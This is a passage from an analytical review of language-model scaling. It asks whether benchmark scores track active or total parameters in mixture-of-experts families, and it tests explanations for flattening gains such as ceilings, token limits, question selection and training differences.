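There is much less evidence in pooled data that scores follow active parameters. Steele and Katz (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models*, gave four models sets of invented documents and asked them to infer a hidden string, such as a relative's name followed by a birth year. In the harder version, these facts appeared in different places. Each model had 15 trials of the harder version, with up to 50 guesses per trial, and worked either alone or as a team of three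 copies with different roles.

| Model | Total (billions) | Active (billions) | Success alone | Success as a team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 16B | 16 | 2.4 | 0% | 26.7% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 8 | 8 | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 47 | 12 | 40.0% | 53.3% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 13 | 13 | 6.7% | 20.0% |

Steele and Katz conclude that Mixtral performs in line with its 12 billion active parameters rather than its 47 billion total, though they call the evidence suggestive. The scores give little support to this conclusion. LLaMA-2 13B, the dense model closest to Mixtral in active size, trails it by 33 points in both settings. Among the three largest models by active count, scores fall as that count rises.

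Linear fits to the team scores give an R² of 0.04 for active parameters and 0.03 for total parameters. For models working alone, the values are 0.31 and 0.12. With four models, a change in one score could make total parameters the better fit, and each score has a standard error of up to 13 points.

The models also come from different generations and three developers. LLaMA-3 8B beats the larger LLaMA-2 13B by 60 points in the team setting, a gap Steele and Katz attribute to better training. A training difference that large could hide almost any effect of either parameter count. The experiment is compatible with active parameters driving reasoning, but it can't support a general law.

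### When a larger model does worse

The choice of count also determines which of two models is "larger". This matters for inverse scaling, in which a larger model does worse than a smaller one from the same family. In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) looked for inverse scaling in four families of vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Each of the 19 models answered 29,386 questions, divided into subtasks such as reassembling a jigsaw.

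The researchers compared every pair of models within a family on every subtask with at least 20 questions. They counted a case of inverse scaling when the smaller model got at least 5 more questions right than the larger one. Ordering models by total parameters, they found 375 cases in 10,434 comparisons. Many could be due to chance, since only 133 were statistically significant even before correcting for the number of tests.

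Of the 375 cases of inverse scaling, 193 involve two dense models, so they remain whether size is measured by active or total parameters. The other 182 involve at least one MoE model. Inverse scaling occurs in 3.5% of comparisons between dense models and 3.7% of the rest, so MoE models are not its main source.

Ranking models by active instead of total parameters reverses the order of 7 of the 47 model pairs. Qwen3-VL 30B-A3B, for example, is larger than the dense 4B model by total parameters but smaller by active ones. Three of the paper's ten strongest cases would no longer count as inverse scaling. The overall number of cases could still rise, because every clear win for the MoE model in a reversed pair would become a new case. To avoid this ambiguity, Saxena and colleagues also repeat the analysis on pairs in which one model has at least twice as many active parameters as the other.

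Even in the strongest case, the jigsaw subtask, the number of active parameters does not explain the gap in scores. The 4B model scores 84% and the 30B-A3B model, which has fewer active parameters, scores 60%. But the dense 32B model has eight times as many active parameters as the 4B model and scores only 62%.

### What a better regression would need

Differences between developers can affect scores more than either parameter count does. On Li's factual questions, DeepSeek V4 Flash scores 74.8% with 284 billion total parameters and 13 billion active, while Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 scores 53.8% with 300 billion total and 47 billion active. Their totals are almost the same, but the 21-point gap is larger than a tenfold increase in size would normally produce. Because the model with fewer active parameters scores higher, pairs like this one lower the estimated effect of active parameters, whatever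 the real cause of the gap.

None of these studies fits total and active parameters together on reasoning, coding or agent benchmarks. A suitable regression would give each family its own starting level:

score = family level + b · log₁₀(active) + c · log₁₀(total)

The family level absorbs whatever a developer's models of one generation share, including most of the effect of release date. The regression then estimates b and c only from differences within families. Each benchmark needs its own b and c, and every model should run under the same test conditions. The regression should also include training tokens where developers publish them, because they can differ within a family, as they do in Llama 4.

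The families also have to contain pairs of models that differ in one parameter count but not the other. Suppose each model's score departs from its family's trend by about 2 points for reasons unrelated to size. To estimate b to within 2.5 points, the regression would need about 5 pairs with equal total parameters and a tenfold difference in active parameters. Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 each have a pair close to this. Estimating c equally well would take about 14 pairs with equal active parameters and a fourfold difference in total parameters. Such pairs are rare, but Llama 4 has one.

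## Why gains can seem to flatten at the top of a family

The regressions above assume that each tenfold increase in size adds the same number of points. But the largest model in a family often gains fewer points per tenfold increase than the smaller ones did. This may mean that size has started to help less. It may also result from the choice of active or total parameters as the measure of size, from a benchmark with few hard questions left, or from how developers trained and tested the largest model.

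### Active parameters that grow more slowly than the total

The last step in the Qwen3.5 family, from 122B-A10B to 397B-A17B, raises the total 3.25 times but the active count only 1.7 times, which by itself can look like diminishing returns on the total axis. The size of the distortion depends on the separate effects of active parameters (b) and total parameters (c):

slope on the total axis = c + b × (decades of active growth ÷ decades of total growth)

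When both counts grow in proportion, the ratio in brackets is 1 and the slope is b + c, the same as for dense models. Several families depart from this:

| Step | Activation ratio | Decades of active growth per decade of total growth |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3, 30B-A3B to 120B-A12B | 10% → 10% | 1.00 |
| Nemotron 3, 120B-A12B to 550B-A55B | 10% → 10% | 1.00 |
| Nemotron 3.5, 74B-A9B to 120B-A12B | 12% → 10% | 0.60 |
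| Qwen3.5, 35B-A3B to 122B-A10B | 8.6% → 8.2% | 0.96 |
| Qwen3.5, 122B-A10B to 397B-A17B | 8.2% → 4.3% | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek V4, Flash to Pro | 4.6% → 3.1% | 0.77 |
| Llama 4, Scout to Maverick | 16% → 4.3% | 0 |

The last column also shows how much flattening this cause can produce. In the final Qwen3.5 step, the slope would fall to 45% of its normal value if only active parameters mattered, and to about 73% if the two counts mattered equally. A larger drop would need another explanation. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) lists the Nemotron 3.5 sizes, which show that even a small change in the activation ratio matters when two models are close in size.

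NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 family is a useful contrast because its ratio stays at 10%. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) report scores on many of the same benchmarks. Both parameter counts grow fourfold between the two models, so each gain has the same slope on either axis:

| Benchmark | Nano, 30B-A3B | Super, 120B-A12B | Points per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench, following instructions | 71.5% | 72.6% | 2 |
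| MMLU-Pro, academic knowledge | 78.3% | 83.7% | 9 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 73.0% | 79.2% | 10 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 10.6% | 18.3% | 13 |
| LiveCodeBench v6, programming | 68.3% | 78.7% | 17 |
| TauBench V2, customer-service tasks | 49.0% | 61.2% | 20 |
| Terminal Bench, hard subset | 8.5% | 25.8% | 29 |
| AA-LCR, long documents | 35.9% | 58.3% | 37 |

Super came out four months after Nano, so newer training may explain some of these gains. Detecting a plateau would also require a third model, because two models give only one slope per benchmark. That would mean testing the post-trained version of Nemotron 3 Ultra, the 550B-A55B model, on the same benchmarks.

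### Why developers make their largest models sparser

Developers choose the total and active parameter counts for different reasons. According to Liew and colleagues, the total determines how much memory a model needs, and the active count determines how much compute it takes to run. Accounts of Marin 535B-A23B, a recent model, show how this works in training.

Dial (2026) explains in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* that the research organization Open Athena had 768 of NVIDIA's GB200 chips from mid-July and wanted the best possible model by December. After preparation and a safety margin, that left about 80 days for training. The fixed number of chips and days limited the training compute, so using more active parameters meant training on fewer tokens. The finished run, with 23 billion active parameters and 18 trillion tokens, used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. Doubling the active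 parameters would have left time for only half the tokens. A dense model with 535 billion parameters would have needed about 23 times as many operations for the same tokens, which would have taken five years on the same chips.

Extra experts add little computation, so the limit on total parameters is memory. Wojdyla (2026), in *Expert parallelism at hero scale*, calculates that training takes 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimizer state. A model with 535 billion parameters therefore needs almost 8 tebibytes, before counting activations. A rack of 64 working chips has 11.6 tebibytes of memory.

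The team first planned a 360B-A23B model, the largest it could fit on one rack when every chip had to gather a layer's weights before using them. It then switched to expert parallelism, which keeps each expert on its own chip and sends the tokens' representations there. This made room for about 50% more parameters at the same active size, lowering the activation ratio from 6.4% to 4.3%. The change moves the model 0.17 decades to the right on the total axis and not at all on the active axis.

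Under expert parallelism, the software gave each expert a fixed capacity and therefore dropped 3.4% of the assignments of tokens to experts. Moving tokens between chips also takes time, so the team halved the length of each token's representation before sending it.

Serving costs give developers another reason to favor sparse models. Epoch AI, a research group, compares MoE and dense models using examples from GPT-4's generation. When a server reads a prompt, it processes many tokens together and is limited by arithmetic, so cost depends mainly on the number of active parameters. The same is true when it generates text slowly for many users at once. Fast generation requires smaller batches. Below about 300 tokens per batch on NVIDIA's H100 chip, reading the weights from memory takes longer than the arithmetic, so total parameters matter much more.

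GPT-4, which Epoch AI assumes has 1.8 trillion parameters, is estimated to cost about as much to run as a dense model with 275 billion parameters when generating text slowly and 950 billion when generating it quickly. A sparse flagship is therefore cheapest to run when it has enough users to fill large batches. Smaller models often have to fit on a single card, where every added expert takes up scarce memory. This may be why some developers increase total parameters most in their largest models.

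A low ratio of active to total parameters isn't the only way to cut the cost of running a model, though. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that, with 8,000 tokens of input and 64,000 of output, the model generates text 1.6 times as fast as Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and 4.8 times as fast as the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6. It is faster even though it uses 55 billion parameters per token, compared with 17 billion for the Qwen model and 32 billion for Kimi. NVIDIA credits the model's Mamba layers, which avoid much of the computation that attention requires on long texts. Some of the lead may come from software, because NVIDIA ran its own model on a different serving program from the others.

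### Scores close to the ceiling

A model that already answers 94% of questions correctly can gain at most 6 points. Each further improvement then adds fewer points, even if the model is getting better as quickly as before.

*Measuring the Professional Educational Competence of Foundation Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents EDU 1.0, a benchmark of 10,012 questions from examinations that teachers take in the United States, China and India. With thinking turned on, Qwen3.5 scores 83.9% at 4B, 87.1% at 9B, 90.8% at 35B-A3B and 94.1% at 397B-A17B. The paper reports gains between successive sizes of 9.1, 6.3 and 3.1 points per tenfold increase in total parameters, and describes them as diminishing returns.

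Log-odds remove much of the compression. They are the logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 2.2. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds raises a score of 50% by 12 points, a score of 84% by about 6 and a score of 94% by about 2. Li, Zhang and colleagues do not report log-odds, but their published scores are enough to calculate them, along with slopes for the same models without thinking and for the Indian questions alone:

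| Scores used | 4B to 9B | 9B to 35B-A3B | 35B-A3B to 397B-A17B | Last step, per decade of active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking, points | 9.1 | 6.3 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| Thinking, log-odds | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| No thinking, points | 9.9 | 8.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| No thinking, log-odds | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Thinking, Indian questions, points | 15.0 | 11.0 | 4.3 | 6.0 |
| Thinking, Indian questions, log-odds | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

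All columns except the last use decades of total parameters. With thinking, the slope in points falls by two-thirds from the first step to the last. In log-odds it falls by 38%, or by only 13% if the last step is measured in active parameters. The 13% figure assumes that only active parameters matter. If total and active parameters matter equally, the slope of the last step is 0.53 and the fall is 28%.

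Even the difference between 0.74 and 0.64 may be due to chance. The confidence intervals in the paper imply standard errors of about 0.11 and 0.07 for these two slopes, treating the scores as independent.

The results without thinking provide a check, because the same four models score lower, between 76.3% and 90.4%, and have more room to improve. Their slopes in log-odds barely fall, even when plotted against total parameters. Thinking adds between 0.48 and 0.57 in log-odds for every model, with no downward trend as the models get larger, although it adds 7.6 percentage points for the smallest model and only 3.7 for the largest.

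The middle step is harder to interpret because it goes from a dense model to an MoE model. Total parameters grow almost fourfold while active parameters fall by two-thirds. On knowledge tests, the earlier comparison with dense Qwen3.5 models gave 35B-A3B a dense-equivalent size of about 20 billion parameters. With that size, the middle slope would be about 1.1 in log-odds, steeper than the slope before it. The smooth decline from 9.1 to 6.3 to 3.1 therefore depends partly on treating 35B-A3B as a 35-billion-parameter model.

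Log-odds also suit questions with a fixed answer better than open-ended ones. About 8,900 of the questions have a fixed answer, while about 1,100 ask for essays, interview answers or lesson plans. Two language models grade the open-ended answers and can give partial credit, so the score isn't a share of right answers. One of the graders is Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, so it grades its own answers. The Indian examinations avoid both problems because all 3,421 of their questions are multiple choice. On these questions, the slope falls from 0.91 to 0.70 even when the last step uses active parameters, but the difference is only about one standard error.

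The real ceiling may also be lower than 100%. On the teaching demonstrations, the three leading systems differ in size but all score between 88.5% and 88.9%, perhaps because the graders rarely give full marks. If the highest achievable average on the whole benchmark were 98%, the log-odds slopes with thinking would be 0.84, 0.77 and 0.62. The last slope would be 0.86 per decade of active parameters, so gains would no longer slow as active parameters increase.

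Harder questions are a more direct test. Li, Zhang and colleagues built EDU-Verse, a subset of 1,050 questions that at least one of three leading models had answered incorrectly. The spread among the leading models widened from 12.6 to 37.1 points. But Qwen3.5-397B-A17B was one of the three, and choosing questions because a model failed them lowers that model's score. EDU-Verse can therefore show that the full benchmark hides differences between models, but a fair slope for Qwen3.5 would require hard questions chosen by testing models outside the family.

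### A limit on answer length

A larger model can also score lower because it reaches its output limit before it finishes answering. In *SOOHAK*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested models on new mathematics problems from mathematicians and students. The 702 problems in SOOHAK-Mini range from school olympiads to early graduate courses, and the 340 in the Challenge set are harder. A model gets credit for a problem if any of three attempts is right.

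| Model | Token limit | SOOHAK-Mini | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 16,384 | 71.23% | 15.59% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 | 16,384 | 67.66% | 15.00% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 | 81,920 | 70.23% | 22.35% |

At the usual output limit, the larger model trails by 3.6 points on SOOHAK-Mini despite having over six times as many total and active parameters. Making the limit five times as long raises its score by 2.6 points there and by 7.4 on the Challenge set. Son and colleagues conclude that output length was holding the model back. They did not run the smaller model with the longer limit, so it might still lead if both models had that limit. The 22.35% also doesn't prove that the larger model is better, because the comparison would use different limits for the two models. With 702 problems, a gap of 3.6 points is only about 1.5 standard errors if the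 two results are independent.

The choice of problems may also help explain the tie on the Challenge set. The researchers added most of these problems only after several large open models, including Qwen3-235B, had failed to solve them. They do not list the 30B model among those they used. As with EDU-Verse, selecting problems this way lowers the larger model's score relative to the smaller one's.

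The share of answers that reach the token limit is the best check on this cause. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested Qwen3-8B on GSM8K at several limits, keeping the weights, prompts and scoring the same:

| Token limit | Accuracy | Answers cut off |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

Verma recommends raising the limit until almost no answers reach it and the score stops improving. Every model in a family needs this check, because the largest model doesn't always write the longest answers. On BeyondBench, a set of algorithmic problems, the average answer from the dense Qwen3 models shrinks from about 7,900 tokens at 0.6B to 4,600 at 32B. A strict limit would lower the small models' scores more and make the curve look steeper.

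### Differences in training

Post-training can also change the shape of a curve. The clearest mistake is to mix base models, which have had only pretraining, with finished ones. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports 50.0% on GPQA for its base model, compared with 79.2% for the finished Nemotron 3 Super. Plotting these scores together would show a 29-point fall as the model grew 4.6 times larger.

Smaller mismatches are harder to notice. On EDU 1.0, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with thinking scores 85.2%, which is 5.6 points below its predecessor, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. That drop is larger than the gain from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. The newer model scores almost the same with and without thinking, although Li, Zhang and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper that thinking helped it in 18 of 20 groups of questions. The low score may therefore be an error in the published table.

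Pretraining can also be less stable for the largest model. The loss of Nemotron 3 Ultra began to rise at about 8 trillion tokens and again at about 16 trillion. NVIDIA traced the first rise to a reduction in numerical precision but could not establish the cause of the second. It responded by lowering the learning rate early and ending the run at 20 trillion tokens. Routing also became uneven in the first MoE layer, where the busiest expert was receiving about 12 times the average load by 12 trillion tokens. In the typical layer, the busiest expert's load stayed near 1.2 times the average.

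NVIDIA does not claim that uneven routing caused the trouble, and the finished model may have lost little. Still, experts that receive few tokens learn less, so a model with badly uneven routing has fewer useful parameters than its total. A shorter training run also leaves fewer tokens per parameter, which eventually lowered mathematics scores but not recall in the small models of Nakamura and colleagues.

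### Dense families flatten too

Dense models' curves can also flatten, and reasons based on activation ratios cannot explain this. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) generates new problems for each test so that models cannot have memorized the answers. The problems range from arithmetic to puzzles such as Sudoku that require searching through many combinations, and the overall score is the average of an Easy, a Medium and a Hard suite.

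The dense Qwen3 models gain 6.49 points from 8B to 14B but only 1.79 from 14B to 32B, which Srivastava and colleagues interpret as saturation. The dense Qwen3 scores in *SOOHAK* allow a comparison across three tests, in points per decade:

| Step | BeyondBench | SOOHAK-Mini | SOOHAK Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B to 1.7B | 39 | 23 | 6 |
| 1.7B to 8B | 21 | 21 | 5 |
| 8B to 14B | 27 | 23 | 13 |
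| 14B to 32B | 5 | 12 | 9 |

The last step is weak on BeyondBench, about half as steep as the others on SOOHAK-Mini, and not unusual on the Challenge set. A plateau that varies this much between benchmarks is little evidence of what larger models can do in general. Problem selection also matters because the researchers accepted some SOOHAK-Mini problems only if Qwen3-32B failed to solve them, but they did not screen problems against the 14B model.

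BeyondBench also reports a small gain earlier in the family, just 1.16 points from 4B to 8B. If Alibaba had stopped at 8B, the family would have seemed to level off, but the next step added 6.49 points. These scores vary by 1 to 3 points between repeated evaluations, which is enough to produce either weak step.

On the Easy suite, the 14B model follows the required answer format 99.3% of the time, compared with 91.6% for the 8B model and 93.1% for the 32B model. From 14B to 32B, the Easy score falls by 2.4 points, while the Medium score rises by 6.9 and the Hard score by 0.9. The 14B model's better formatting probably makes the slope look steeper from 8B to 14B and flatter from 14B to 32B. Without the 14B model, the slope from 8B to 32B is 14 points per tenfold increase in parameters.

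Post-training may also have contributed to the break. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, Alibaba put the 32B model through a full sequence of reasoning and reinforcement-learning stages, but trained the 14B and smaller models mainly to imitate larger ones. The step from 14B to 32B therefore changes the training method as well as the size.

Even so, some of the slowdown on BeyondBench appears to be real. Scores rise by 37 points per tenfold increase in parameters from 0.6B to 4B, but by 10 from 4B to 32B. The slope also falls in log-odds, from about 1.6 to 0.45, and an overall score of 68% is far from the ceiling. However, log-odds can exaggerate a slowdown when a family starts with low scores, because they stretch scores near zero as much as scores near 100%. The older Qwen2.5 family starts at 9%, and its slope falls mildly in points, from 23 up to 7B to 17 between 7B and 72B, but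 by about half in log-odds, from 1.5 to 0.7.

Dense-equivalent sizes are also unreliable when dense models' scores change little with size. Qwen3-30B-A3B scores 69.0% on BeyondBench, slightly above the dense 32B model's 68.1%, despite using about a tenth as many parameters per token. This is weaker evidence that scores follow total parameters than it appears, because the dense 14B model is only 2.7 points behind the MoE model. An error of that size would change the dense-equivalent size by a factor of more than two.

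### Telling the causes apart

Several causes can act on one curve, as they do on EDU 1.0, so one explanation does not rule out the others. Each leaves a different trace:

| Cause | What it predicts | Check that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters grow more slowly than total | The curve bends against total parameters and straightens against active ones | Plot both axes, and compare with a family whose activation ratio is constant |
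| Scores approach a ceiling | Gains shrink in points but much less in log-odds | Convert to log-odds, and retest on harder questions |
| Answers reach the token limit | The affected model improves when the limit rises | Report the share of answers cut off for every model, and raise the limit for all of them |
| Question selection | Models that helped filter the questions score lower than similar models that did not | Select questions with models from other families |
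| Post-training or formatting | The break comes at one model and affects some tasks much more than others | Compare base models with each other, and report formatting errors separately |
| Too few training tokens per parameter | Recall keeps improving while mathematics stalls or declines | Compare tokens per total parameter, and train the largest model for longer |
| Chance | The weak step moves or disappears in another test | Calculate an error range for each slope, and use several benchmarks |
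| A real fall in the benefit of size | The slope falls on both axes and in log-odds, on several benchmarks | Repeat the comparison after the checks above, with dense models from the same family |
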